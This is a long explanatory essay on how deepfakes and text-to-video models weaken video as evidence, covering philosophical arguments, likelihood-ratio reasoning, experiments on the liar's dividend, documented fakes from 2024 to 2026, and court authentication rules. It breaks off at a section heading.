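Neither viewers nor detectors are accurate enough to settle whether a single clip is real, so anyone who relies on a video also has to consider how likely someone was to fake it. For most of the history of film this was very unlikely, and philosophers rarely asked why people trusted recordings until face-swapping software spread. The main arguments date from 2019 to 2023, before text-to-video models could make a believable scene, so their examples are mostly altered faces and voices.

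### A check on what people say

Most people know about public events only through what others tell them, which philosophers call testimony. *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (Rini, 2020) argues that recordings help keep testimony honest.

A recording can expose a false account afterwards, which Rini calls acute correction. In 1974 Richard Nixon's aides were still assuring the public that he was innocent of the Watergate cover-up. Then Nixon had to hand over a tape on which he ordered the CIA to interfere in the FBI's inquiry, and he resigned within weeks. A recording can also help when honest witnesses disagree. Thousands of people were present when John Kennedy was shot in 1963, but their accounts of the gunfire conflicted, and investigators used Abraham Zapruder's home film to compare them. Rini cautions that, according to one theory, the first shot came before Zapruder started filming,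 so investigators who assumed that the film covered all the shots got the timing wrong.

Recordings also affect what people say, because someone who knows that a camera may have caught an event has a reason to describe it accurately, even if no recording turns up. Rini calls this passive regulation and considers it more important than acute correction. After Donald Trump fired FBI director James Comey in 2017, he hinted that he might have tapes of their conversations. When Trump admitted that he had none, many observers trusted Comey more, because Comey had given his account knowing that tapes might exist.

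Rini worries more that people will stop believing recordings than that they will believe fakes. She imagines that a damaging recording of a politician appears and the politician says it is fake. Experts argue for weeks about blinks and lip movements, and the public splits along party lines. Whoever is right, everyone learns that a person can reasonably challenge a recording. Rini calls such an episode a backstop crisis. After enough of these crises, people who describe public events would have little reason to fear that a recording will contradict them.

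Two American law professors, Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, had already described the politician's advantage in a 2019 article in the California Law Review. They used the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a person gains by dismissing a genuine recording as fake. Rini quotes their prediction that some people will avoid accountability by "denouncing authoritative video and audio as deep fakes" as the public learns how convincing fakes can be. A liar can benefit without making a fake, as long as other people know that good ones exist. The dividend is awkward to counter because warning people about fakes also makes false denials more plausible.

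Rini explains what would be lost by comparing photographs with paintings. She had visited the ruined temple at Agrigento in Sicily, and when she later saw Leo von Klenze's painting of it, something looked wrong. A photograph showed that Klenze had changed the temple's position to improve the composition. The photograph could correct the painting because a photograph's content depends much less on the honesty and skill of the person who made it. If viewers have to ask who made a video and whether to trust that person, the video becomes more testimony and is no longer an independent check.

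### How much a video proves

Don Fallis, a philosopher at Northeastern University, describes the damage as a matter of degree. His paper *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) uses a theory in which a signal carries information by changing how probable something is. Deepfakes make false positives (videos of things that never happened) more likely, so each video carries less information. In Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), Fallis says that if fakes became cheap and easy to make, videos would be "no more evidential, no more probative, than a drawing".

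A likelihood ratio expresses this in numbers. It compares how probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false. If $E$ is an event and $V$ is a video that appears to show it, then

$$\frac{P(E\mid V)}{P(\neg E\mid V)}=\frac{P(E)}{P(\neg E)}\times\frac{P(V\mid E)}{P(V\mid\neg E)}$$

The fraction on the left is the odds that the event happened, given the video. The first fraction on the right is the odds before anyone saw the video, and the second is the likelihood ratio.

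The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an event has a prior probability of 1%, a video of it would exist with probability 0.5 if it happened, and a matching fake would exist with probability 0.0005 if it did not. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 divided by 0.0005, or 1,000. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 99 by 1,000 gives about 10 to 1, so the video raises belief in the event from 1% to 91%. If the probability of a matching fake rises to 0.05, the ratio falls to 10, and the same video raises belief only to 9%.

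| Probability of a matching fake | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the video, starting from 1% | Belief after the video, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 1,000 | 91% | 99.9% |
| 0.005 | 100 | 50% | 99% |
| 0.05 | 10 | 9% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1% | 50% |

In the last row, a fake is as likely to exist without the event as a real video is with it, so the video is no evidence that the event happened. The last column shows that a weak video can still be good evidence for something that was already fairly likely. Video loses the most value as evidence for surprising events, which are the ones people most want recorded.

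The probability in the first column is the chance that somebody would have made and circulated a fake of this particular event, not the share of all videos that are fake. That chance may be high for an atrocity in a war and close to zero for a traffic jam, even though the same software can fake both.

Several recordings can together be strong evidence even if each one is weak. If each video has a likelihood ratio of 10 and the videos are independent, two of them raise the probability that the event happened from 1% to 50%, and three raise it to 91%. But three clips from the same anonymous account are not independent, because a forger who made one could have made the others.

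### Why range matters as much as realism

A matching fake can exist only if somebody wants to make it, has tools that can show the event, and gets a result good enough to pass as real. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of these three conditions, each calculated assuming the earlier ones hold.

Suppose the chance that someone wants to fake the event is 0.1, and half of the finished fakes would pass. If a willing forger has only a 1% chance of being able to show the event at all, the probability of a matching fake is

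$$0.1\times0.01\times0.5=0.0005$$

If a new tool can show any event, the probability becomes

$$0.1\times1\times0.5=0.05$$

These are the two values in the earlier example. Belief falls from 91% to 9% although the fakes look no better. If the old tool had become perfectly realistic without showing a wider range of events, the probability of a fake would only have doubled to 0.001, and the video would still have raised belief to 83%. With other starting numbers, realism could matter more. Because the chances multiply, a hundredfold improvement in range weakens video as evidence as much as a hundredfold improvement in realism.

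Face swaps mainly threaten the credibility of recordings of known people, and Rini writes about deepfakes of this kind. Crippen, in *Conceptual and moral ambiguities of deepfakes*, also describes deepfakes as manipulated camera recordings, and traces much of their harm to the belief that photographs capture real events. A fully generated clip relies on the same belief but doesn't start from a recording.

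Scene generation extends the threat to recordings of events, places and strangers. Rini's argument suggests that much of the testimony recordings protect is about such subjects. She concedes that most people do not expect to be recorded at home, but in a city they know that security cameras and other people's phones are probably filming. So she thinks recordings mainly regulate testimony about public events, including what ordinary people say about them. For example, Zapruder's film of Kennedy's assassination helped to check bystanders' accounts.

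Well-known people can also disprove a fake more easily than strangers can. A minister can produce a diary, staff who were present and hours of genuine footage for comparison. Few viewers know how an unnamed man in a street fight normally looks or moves, and they may never learn whether he exists. Fakes of large events are also easier to disprove, because thousands of residents can confirm that their town didn't flood. The hardest fakes to disprove are therefore probably those of small events with few witnesses, such as an assault on an empty street.

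Scene generation also lets liars dismiss more kinds of real footage as fake. When fake video mostly meant altered faces, an army accused of shelling a village could not plausibly dismiss footage of burning houses as a face swap. It can now say that a model generated the whole scene.

### Trust in sources

In *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, Habgood-Coote (2023) disputes that people trusted the picture itself, arguing that Rini's choice between trusting a picture and trusting the person who made it leaves out trust in groups whose members follow shared rules. A shopper who reads a weighing scale, for example, relies on the people who designed, operate and maintain it without knowing any of them, which the philosopher Sandy Goldberg calls diffuse reliance. Habgood-Coote thinks people rely on recordings in the same way, so whether a video deserves belief depends on how well people enforce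 the rules for filming, editing and publishing.

Habgood-Coote draws on fellow philosopher Dominic Lopes, who noted in 2016 that digital photographs had become easy to alter without any catastrophe. Lopes thought this was because people who use photographs to establish facts treat manipulation as unprofessional and punish it. Habgood-Coote accepts that deceptive deepfakes break these rules and lower the standing of video, but he calls the loss Fallis describes "merely quantitative" and too modest to cut people off from a shared reality.

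A likelihood ratio can account for this objection if it is specific to the video's source. A news agency that checks the footage it buys and fires staff who fake it might keep the chance of publishing a matching fake at 0.0005, even when anyone with a computer could make one. For an anonymous account, the chance might be 0.05. The same clip would then raise belief to 91% if the agency published it, but only to 9% if the anonymous account did.

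According to Habgood-Coote, Rini could reply that ranking videos by source concedes her point, because a video that is only as credible as its source is a form of testimony and cannot independently check other testimony. Habgood-Coote doubts that losing that check would be a disaster, because people may already test many sources against one another instead of relying on one especially trusted kind.

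That answer works best when there are several sources. It helps less when the only record is one bystander's phone video, and bystanders do not belong to a profession that can punish faking. Rini also notes that people from marginalised groups gained the most from recordings, because others often did not believe them. Black people in the United States, for example, could answer that disbelief with phone videos of police violence against them. If a video's credibility depends again on the standing of the person who filmed it, these groups have the most to lose.

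### Faked photographs

Critics also point out that people have long faked photographs. In 1920 Arthur Conan Doyle published an article vouching for photographs of fairies that two girls had taken in Yorkshire. Kodak's technicians had refused to certify the pictures but saw no sign of faking. Sixty years later the women admitted that the fairies were cardboard drawings. Soviet retouchers removed Stalin's three companions one by one from a 1926 photograph until he stood alone. Habgood-Coote argues that such precedents make deepfakes less of a break with the past than the alarming predictions suggest.

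Rini discusses these examples and gives four reasons why video is different. One is that moving pictures feel more like ordinary experience than still ones, so losing trust in them could be more disturbing. Another is that machine learning makes it possible to fake a video quickly enough to answer a challenge. In 2016 a reporter accused Trump's campaign manager of grabbing her arm, and the campaign replied that none of the cameras present had caught it. Journalists then found two videos from different angles, which were convincing partly because nobody could have faked them in time.

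Rini also argues that cheap production would let people flood the internet with conflicting fakes, until viewers gave up and believed whatever suited them. Rini's last reason is that photographs may have kept their credibility only because people could ask for a video when a photograph looked doubtful. If video becomes doubtful too, people will have nothing similar to fall back on.

Text-to-video models have strengthened the arguments about speed and volume. By the end of 2024 an open-weight model could make a five-second clip in two seconds. The last argument is weaker, because courts and newspapers relied on photographs for decades before ordinary people carried video cameras. Something else must have supported that trust, perhaps professional rules, as Habgood-Coote would expect, or the skill needed to make a good darkroom fake, which would fit Fallis's account.

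Other philosophers think the danger is smaller than Rini and Fallis suggest. *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections* (Sorell, 2022) argues that deepfakes are not especially well suited to producing believable political misinformation. *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (Atencia-Linares, 2022) compares videos with the signals animals send each other. It accepts that deepfakes may cause more false positives but argues that the threat might still be negligible.

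Deepfakes may threaten knowledge even when nobody is fooled. In a well-known philosophical example, a driver passes through an area full of barn fronts with nothing behind them and happens to look at the one real barn. The driver correctly believes it is a barn, but only by luck. Cardiff University's *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Problems of Safe Belief* applies this example to someone who watches a genuine video but could easily have formed the same belief from a deepfake.

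One possible answer is that the belief is safe enough if sophisticated fakes are rare. *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* considers and rejects this defence of the philosopher Duncan Pritchard's theory of knowledge. Pritchard's theory depends on how easily a belief could have been wrong, not on how probable an error is. He designed it that way partly because of lotteries, where a ticket holder is almost certain to lose but does not know before the draw that they will. But the probability of error is usually what matters to someone deciding whether to act on a video.

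### Testing the liar's dividend

A false denial changes the likelihood ratio by persuading people that a fake was more probable than they had thought. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) used five experiments with 15,287 American adults, run between February 2021 and November 2022, to test whether such denials help politicians. Participants learned about a real incident in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something offensive or embarrassing. None of the four was still in office or running for it.

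In two of the experiments, some participants watched a video of the incident and others read a text based on its transcript. The politician then either stayed silent or falsely called the story misinformation. One version of this claim stressed how hard it had become to know what was true, while the other blamed political opponents. Participants said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician. The table shows how much support changed compared with silence, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers varied.

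| False claim | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can tell what is true | +0.19 | +0.24 | No significant change | No significant change |
| Opponents are behind it | +0.15 | +0.21 | No significant change | +0.14 |

Both claims worked against text reports. In the 2021 experiment, 44% of people who read about the incident without any response from the politician said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also received a false claim. Across the text experiments, blaming opponents raised support by 0.28 standard deviations in the politician's own party and 0.17 in the other party. The denial moved both sides in the same direction, though from very different starting points, whereas Rini had expected opinion to split along party lines.

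Only one of four tests found that a politician benefited from falsely denying a video. Schiff and colleagues suggest several reasons for the exception. By November 2022 the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22% to 8%. The second experiment also came just after an election, when partisan feeling was high, and used a different recruitment service. The wording may also have made text easier to deny, because the politician only had to deny a written story but had to claim that someone had faked the video. The gap between text and video in the 2021 experiment was only just statistically significant, so these results are moderate evidence that video resisted false denials at the time, when few people had seen a fully generated scene.

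The gains did not always come from changing people's minds about the facts. In a text experiment with a clearly worded question, 44% of those who got no response believed the politician had really made the remark, against 35% or 36% of those who got a false claim, but the other experiments found mixed or no effects on belief. For a written story, the false claim still produced 0.10 standard deviations more support than an apology. A plain denial fell in between and was not clearly different from either. According to a summary of the research, Schiff and colleagues found that fact-checking could eliminate the gains.

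Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, tested video again and found a large effect. They ran their experiment in early 2024 with 182 people, mostly students, recruited through German-language channels. Each participant watched a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech, saw an allegation of drunkenness, and then read an invented statement in which the politician either apologised or called the clip a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 after the false deepfake claim and 2.97 and 3.01 after the apology, a difference of about one standard deviation.

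The false claim also made people more likely to think the clip was manipulated. On another seven-point scale, where 4 meant undecided, ratings rose from 4.09 to 5.21 for one clip and from 3.32 to 4.12 for the other. Even after one politician had apologised, the average viewer was undecided about whether the genuine clip was real.

Grohmann and colleagues compared the lie with an apology, which admits the offence, whereas the earlier video experiments compared it with silence. The belief that the clip was manipulated accounted for only about a sixth of the difference in leadership ratings (0.20 of 1.22 points). Much of the rest may reflect how bad it looks to admit to drunkenness. The participants also did not know the politicians and could not vote for them. Grohmann's group points out that about half of the videos in the earlier experiments were somewhat familiar to viewers, which could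 have made those videos harder to discredit. The new result suggests that a politician caught on an unfamiliar video may do better by lying than by apologising, but it does not show that lying works better than saying nothing.

A false accusation can also come from someone other than the person in the video. Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, showed people a genuine political video about the European Union's Green Deal, followed by an invented fact-check describing it as either containing misinformation or being a deepfake. Both accusations made the video less credible, and the effect lasted three days later among the 788 people who took part in the second round. People's views on the policies did not change, and they found the deepfake accusation less believable than the misinformation accusation.

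Rini's larger prediction, that doubts about some recordings will spread to all of them, has less support. False claims did not reduce trust in the media compared with silence in the American experiments, or compared with an apology in the German one. But people in *seeing is not believing* doubted genuine videos more after watching AI-generated ones. A single session cannot show the effect of years of disputed recordings.

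Evidence from outside the laboratory partly fits her expectation about partisanship. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) describes reactions to a faked voice recording of Sudan's army chief, General al-Burhan, which circulated in March 2024. Most people who rejected the recording did so because its message clashed with their political views, not because they noticed signs of faking. Some believed it but reinterpreted it to suit their side.

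The experiments on false denials and false accusations all used political scandals or speeches. None tested whether a false denial works against footage of strangers, where viewers have no familiar face or voice to help them judge.

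## What fakes have been found in circulation

Forensics researchers were worried about text-to-video as soon as OpenAI previewed Sora in February 2024. In Scientific American's *Everything to Know About OpenAI’s New Text-to-Video Generator, Sora*, Hany Farid warned that tools like Sora, which need no real footage, could amplify political propaganda and deepfake pornography. Siwei Lyu was concerned about people who scroll past a short clip without studying it. Some existing detectors that his group tried on Sora's sample videos did only slightly better than chance.

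Irene Pasquetto, a misinformation researcher at the University of Maryland, thought the danger was easy to overstate. A real recording with the wrong caption can already start a conspiracy theory, she said, and AI companies profit when people talk about how powerful their models are.

In April 2024, 78% of 1,020 US adults surveyed by Elon University thought AI abuse was likely to affect the result of that year's presidential election, according to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *More than three-fourths of Americans fear abuses of artificial intelligence* (2024). That figure covers more than fake video, because it includes anyone who picked at least one of three abuses: manipulating social media, for instance with fake accounts or bots (73%), generating fake information, video and audio (70%), and persuading people not to vote (62%). About seven in ten did not trust most voters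 to recognise a faked video, and 47% doubted that they could do it themselves.

### The elections of 2024

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University reviewed all 78 entries in WIRED magazine's database of known uses of AI in elections around the world in 2024. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, which they wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute, found no intent to deceive in 39 cases. For example, candidates had translated their speeches, and a Californian with laryngitis had openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. Four of the other 39 were financial scams using fake videos of politicians, which leaves 35 attempts to mislead people about politics. A list that the German Marshall Fund started in September 2023 had 133 entries.

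Kapoor and Narayanan do not sort the cases by medium, so they give no figure for fully generated video. But none of the deceptive political fakes they describe in detail was a generated scene.

| What voters saw or heard | How the forger made it |
|---|---|
| Joe Biden telling people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary | A cloned voice in a recorded phone call |
| Taylor Swift and her fans supporting Donald Trump | Still pictures, some fake and some real |
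| A hit-and-run supposedly involving Kamala Harris | Stage actors in front of a camera |
| Harris slurring her words | Real footage, slowed down |
| Rahul Gandhi predicting that Narendra Modi would win India's election | A real speech with the word "not" cut out |

The Biden call became the most famous AI fake of the American campaign. The magician who made it said it took 20 minutes and cost a dollar, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. The security expert Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact that AI did not drive the spread of two of the biggest falsehoods of the campaign's last weeks, the claim that immigrants were eating pets and the false stories about hurricane relief. But Daniel Schiff, one of the researchers behind the American experiments on the liar's dividend, thought deepfakes had helped stir up hostility between the parties and make misleading impressions of the candidates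 stick.

Simple edits and mislabelled footage, often called cheap fakes, were far more common than AI fakes. The News Literacy Project, an American education charity, found seven times as many cheap fakes as AI fakes in its collection of misinformation about the US election. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than twenty to one.

The timing explains part of this result. Indonesia and India had finished voting before Kling, Dream Machine and Gen-3 Alpha opened to the public in June and July 2024, and OpenAI released Sora only after the American election. The elections of 2024 therefore mostly tested voice cloning, image generators and face manipulation, and are weak evidence about how text-to-video models can affect an election.

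Kapoor and Narayanan did not expect better tools to change much. They estimated that a forger could have made each of the 39 deceptive fakes without AI for a few hundred dollars at most, by hiring an actor, a voice impersonator or a photo editor. Their estimate is convincing for the cases in the database, but a few hundred dollars would not have bought realistic footage of an air raid or a flooded city. Their stronger argument is that the main difficulty for anyone spreading lies is finding an audience, which cheaper production does not solve, and that people mostly accept falsehoods that fit what they already believe.

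### Invented wars, storms and coups

War broke out between Israel and Iran in June 2025, a month after Google launched Veo 3, and fake videos of the fighting spread immediately. GetReal Security, a company Farid co-founded, linked several of them to Veo 3, including scenes of wrecked Israeli aircraft and buildings. BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, reported that the three most-viewed fakes it found had more than 100 million views combined.

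One fake from that war imitated security camera footage. On 23 June Israel bombed Evin prison in Tehran, and a short black-and-white clip of the prison gate exploding appeared online. Israel's foreign minister shared it, and several news organisations used it. Farid and other analysts concluded that it was probably AI-generated, apparently from an old photograph of the gate. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, later traced the clip to a covert network of accounts, which had posted it while the bombing was still going on. Israel did hit the prison, but anyone who used the clip to judge where the bomb fell or how precise the strike was relied on fabricated footage. The grainy picture may have helped the clip pass as real.

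In October 2025 NewsGuard tried to use the newly released Sora 2 to make videos supporting 20 false claims already spreading in some form. The model produced convincing videos for 16 of them, 11 at the first attempt. One showed an election official in Moldova destroying pro-Russian ballots. NewsGuard made these clips itself, so they show what the model would produce rather than what people were sharing. Still, people could now turn a text-only rumour into video within minutes.

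When Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica at the end of October, the news agency AFP identified dozens of fake videos of the storm, most of them with Sora's watermark. From November, dozens of AI images and videos showed supposed Ukrainian soldiers laying down their weapons near the city of Pokrovsk, or weeping as they described how the army had forced them to fight. These often got millions of views, according to an AFP analysis in *Weinende Soldaten, angebliche Desertion* (2026), published by the German and Austrian fact-checking network GADMO.

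The most widely watched fake of that winter was a news report of a coup in France, which a teenager in Burkina Faso posted on TikTok on 9 December 2025 and then on Facebook, where it passed 12 million views. According to Arab News' *Burkinabe teen behind viral French ‘coup’ video has no regrets*, he told AFP that he had learned to make AI videos from a YouTube course, had been producing them seriously only since October, and wanted to earn money. President Emmanuel Macron said that a worried African head of state had written to ask what was happening, and complained that Facebook had refused to remove the video because it did not break the company's rules. The teenager deleted it himself after French journalists contacted him.

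This case weakens the argument that finding an audience is the hard part. TikTok and Facebook gave a teenager working alone an audience for a story that few people in France had any political reason to want. But the case is extreme, and nobody has counted how many similar videos reached almost no one.

Fakes of well-known people continued to circulate alongside the invented scenes. Three days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a deepfake falsely showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race, according to Newswav's *UK democracy under ‘immense strain’*. Connolly was able to deny it immediately, and she won the election.

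### From battlefields to church bells

By 2026 the invented scenes included small, everyday incidents. In August the UK fact-checking charity Full Fact reported on AI clips that appeared to show British police officers knocking thieves off their scooters (*Video compilation of police tackling ‘scooter thieves’ is fake*, 2026). In December it checked an AI video of a woman arguing that churches should stop ringing their bells on Sunday mornings because the noise disturbed Muslims (*Fake video of woman complaining about church bells was made with AI*, 2026).

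Both clips show strangers, so a forger without a text-to-video model would have had to hire actors and film them. The bells video also fits Kapoor and Narayanan's idea that misinformation works by telling people what they already suspect.

People were reusing fake war scenes. Full Fact's *AI mushroom cloud video shared with false claims it shows Ukraine* (2026) describes an AI clip of a huge explosion that had been circulating since 2025. In October 2026, people attached it to claims about Ukrainian military losses. People can therefore put false captions on generated clips, just as they can on old news footage, and the two sometimes appear together. After attacks on Riyadh airport, people shared AI-generated footage of the attacks alongside an old video of Dubai airport, according to Full Fact's *Culture & Society* page.

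During the men's football World Cup in the summer of 2026, fact-checkers found deepfakes as well as real images and videos taken out of context, according to *So much the worse for the facts*, a newsletter from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO). Many of the AI items were sexualised pictures of female fans, intended to attract views and earn a share of advertising money.

Many forgers still didn't need video. Euronews (2026) reported that when the king of Thailand visited Paris in June 2026, an AI-generated picture of Macron kneeling before him spread so widely that Thailand's foreign ministry denied it was real.

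Money may also explain a large group of British fakes. In *New wave of fake stories about curbs on personal freedoms*, the charity Full Fact examined accounts that posted invented government announcements, including night-time curfews and a £500 charge on Christmas decorations. Some clips used a fake King Charles. Four Facebook pages and four TikTok accounts had collected more than 8.4 million views and at least 163,000 shares, according to GB News' *King Charles falsely shown discussing ‘political instability’ in AI fake videos*. Both platforms pay some popular accounts, but Full Fact could not establish whether these accounts had earned anything.

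### How much of the fact-checkers' work is AI

Full Fact predicted from the claims it corrected in 2024 that AI would be a relatively small part of misinformation in 2025, according to its annual review, *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025). But the number of its published fact checks in which it suspected AI rose from four in November 2024 to at least 27 in October 2025. The review describes AI as having gone from a novelty to a routine part of the job.

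On 5 October 2026 Joseph O'Leary, Full Fact's training manager, wrote in *What's the harm?* (2026) that AI-generated false content now made up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks. The share was higher in ImageWhisperer's worldwide *Yearly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026), where 683 (31%) of the 2,189 claims that fact-checking organisations examined between 1 January and 21 April 2026 involved AI.

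| Counted by | Period | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight First Amendment Institute | Elections in 2024 | Known uses of AI, worldwide | 78, half of them deceptive |
| Full Fact | November 2024 | Its fact checks with suspected AI | 4 |
| Full Fact | October 2025 | Its fact checks with suspected AI | At least 27 |
| ImageWhisperer | January to April 2026 | Fact-checked claims involving AI, worldwide | 683 of 2,189 (31%) |
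| Full Fact | October 2026 | AI-generated content as a share of its fact checks | Nearly a quarter |

The rise since 2024 is too large to be chance, but these figures do not show a steady climb. Full Fact published over 750 fact checks and related pieces in 2025, or about 63 a month, so 27 would be more than two fifths of an average month's output. That is well above the one-quarter share it reported a year later. October 2025 may have been exceptional, since false stories about personal freedoms were circulating in large numbers, or the two figures may count different things. Full Fact warned that its 2025 comparison was not rigorous.

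The totals also don't isolate fully generated video, because they include still pictures, cloned voices and altered footage of real people. More than two thirds of the claims in the worldwide tally involved no AI. The named cases leave little doubt that invented scenes have become common since 2025, but no one has published a reliable figure for their share.

### How much harm they do

Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, a study with the University of Westminster, examines 112 pieces of AI-generated or AI-altered misinformation that circulated in Britain between January 2025 and March 2026. They included videos, faked audio, manipulated images and false statements by chatbots, and together had been seen tens of millions of times. The researchers judged that 94 gave people a substantially false understanding of something, while the other 18 were wrong only on a narrow point.

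They then used a model of how false information leads to harm and found that 46 of the items, or 41%, had a substantial potential to cause or contribute to specific consequences, such as street violence, financial loss through scams, damage to health, or abuse of a particular group. The other 66 had little or no such potential, so a false video can be thoroughly misleading and still have few identifiable consequences.

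The 41% is based on the researchers' ratings of the harm each item could do, not on harm that occurred. Some of the harms they considered come only from repeated exposure to many similar claims. They also describe the 112 items as a snapshot, so the percentage does not apply to AI misinformation in general.

One possible harm is worry about fakes. In a YouGov poll for Full Fact in March 2026, 80% of British adults were concerned about political misinformation, and only 3% found it very easy to tell whether an online video was real or AI-generated, according to Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026). Newswav reported in its headline that only 3% of voters could tell the difference, but YouGov asked people how easy they found it and did not test them. In a separate poll for the think tank Demos before the local and devolved elections of May 2026, 42% were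 worried that fake videos or deepfakes of candidates and MPs would affect the elections, and 23% were not (Cooke, 2026). People also worry about fakes they have only read about, so these polls are weak evidence of how many fakes they have come across.

### Real footage called fake

Politicians were dismissing genuine recordings as AI before text-to-video models worked well. In December 2023 Donald Trump complained that an attack advertisement had used AI to make him look bad, although its clips of his blunders were real. In August 2024 he claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to create the crowd in a photograph of her rally at Detroit's airport. Other photographs and videos showed the thousands of people who were there.

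In 2025, politicians questioned whether videos of whole scenes were real. In September a video showed someone throwing objects out of an upper window of the White House. Trump said it was probably AI, though his press office had already told reporters that a contractor was doing maintenance. He added that if something really bad happened, he might have to blame AI. The same week, the United States published footage of its attack on a boat in the Caribbean. Venezuela's communications minister, Freddy Ñáñez, suggested that the video was AI-generated and cited an answer from Google's Gemini. Reuters ran initial checks and found no sign of manipulation.

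Chatbots also discredit real footage without anyone intending to lie. Full Fact reported that in September 2025 xAI's Grok wrongly dated a police video of a large London rally to 2020. Two months later Grok and Google Lens made the opposite mistake and presented fake pictures as genuine images of a stabbing attack on a train near Huntingdon.

Other evidence soon showed that all these denials were wrong, which is why they are on record. If a politician dismissed the only recording of a private meeting, or an army dismissed the only video of a shooting, outsiders might never find out who was telling the truth. These cases show that people in power now use this excuse, but no one has measured how many people believed the denials, so it is unclear how well the excuse works.

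A more ambiguous case followed the riots that broke out in France on 17 October 2026. Four days later, Macron complained about foreign leaders who had blamed migrants and Islamists for the violence. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) treated his remarks as a threat to the credibility of real recordings. The original AFP report, published in *Macron dénonce «des dirigeants qui font campagne»* (Noovo Info, 2026), supports a narrower reading.

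According to AFP, Macron said that AI images had shown scenes that never took place in France. He then said that some people had described an invasion by hordes of migrants and Islamists, and he called that description totally false. He spoke of the riots as events that had happened and said he had seen no visible foreign interference in them, only in the information that spread afterwards. The French word "images" can mean either still pictures or video, so it is unclear whether he was talking about video.

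Macron did not identify the images he disputed or explain how he knew they were fake (*Macron slams as 'stupid' claims by Trump and others blaming Muslim migrants*, Associated Press report in AsiaOne, 2026). At least one picture fits his description, though it is unknown whether he had it in mind. In *Photo of couple stripped bare in Paris riots is an AI-generated fake*, Summers checked an image of an elderly couple whom rioters had supposedly robbed of their clothes, and found that it contained SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's AI tools add to what they make.

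Popular AI concedes that his vagueness does not prove he was dismissing real footage, so the episode does not belong with Trump's and Ñáñez's denials. The complaint about vagueness is still fair, because there was plenty of genuine footage of the violence, and viewers who were told only that some images were fake had no way to know which ones to disbelieve.

### What the counts leave out

Fact-checkers choose claims that are spreading, might do damage and can be checked, rather than taking a random sample of what people watch. Full Fact also rates posts for Meta, the owner of Facebook, which probably affects what its staff see. If they find AI fakes quick to expose, because of a Sora logo or a SynthID watermark, they may check more of them, and the AI share of their work will rise even if the AI share of misinformation does not. The AI share of Full Fact's fact checks, a quarter, therefore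 can't be taken as the AI share of misinformation, and it is certainly far higher than the AI share of all videos.

Fakes that nobody has recognised are missing from every count. Watermarks skew the counts further because they make videos from the commercial tools that add them easier to spot, while someone who runs an open-weight model at home can leave them out. A modest fake, such as a video of a neighbour damaging a car, might go only to an insurer or an employer and never reach a fact-checker, so the published cases tend to be spectacular or viral.

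View counts are also a poor measure of belief. One person can account for several views, a view may last only a few seconds, and many people watch AI videos knowing what they are. The British accounts with the fake policy announcements got about one share for every 52 views, and some of those shares may have been jokes or warnings. Firm evidence of belief exists only in scattered cases, usually because the people who were fooled had to retract something. In autumn 2025, for example, Fox News's website reported on AI videos of women complaining about losing their food benefits as if the women were real, then rewrote the article.

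## How courts and newsrooms authenticate video

A modest fake may reach a court without a fact-checker ever seeing it. Courts check a video mainly by asking who made it and who has handled it since. Journalists ask the same questions, but they often start with an anonymous clip and no witness, so they also compare what it shows with other records of the place and time.

### How a video reaches an American jury

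To show a video to a jury in a US federal court, a party must first authenticate it under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to these rules, describes the standard as low. The party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the video is what the party says it is. The judge decides whether the party has met this standard, and the jury decides whether the video is genuine and how much it proves. A judge who thinks a video is probably fake must therefore admit it if a reasonable jury could find it genuine, unless another rule keeps it out.

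One witness is usually enough to authenticate a video in court. A woman who filmed a fight from her window can testify that the recording shows what she saw, and so can anyone else who watched the fight. If a security camera recorded a burglary that nobody saw, an employee can explain how the system records, how it stamps the time and how the file was copied. For some digital records, Rule 902 lets a party use a written certificate instead of a live witness.

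The police keep a chain of custody, a record of everyone who has held the file. They may calculate a hash, a short string of characters that will almost certainly change if anyone alters the file. A matching hash at trial shows that the file is the same one the police collected, but not that it was genuine when they collected it. Judges often admit a video despite small gaps in the chain and let the jury decide how much the gaps matter.

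The other side can then cross-examine the witness. At the trial of Guy Reffitt, who took part in the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, the judge let the defence lawyer ask a government witness about deepfakes only after the lawyer explained his reasons. The witness said she was "woefully underprepared" to answer questions about them but had no reason to think any of the images were fake, according to LexisNexis' *The Other Side Says Your Evidence Is a Deepfake. Now What?*.

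According to Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), Henry Zhuhao Wang and two co-authors argue that this system assumes people can tell real from synthetic media well enough, or at least know when they can't. The experiments on viewers give reason to doubt both assumptions. But those viewers saw short, silent clips with no context, while jurors also hear witnesses and see the other evidence.

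### Huang, Puloka and Mendones

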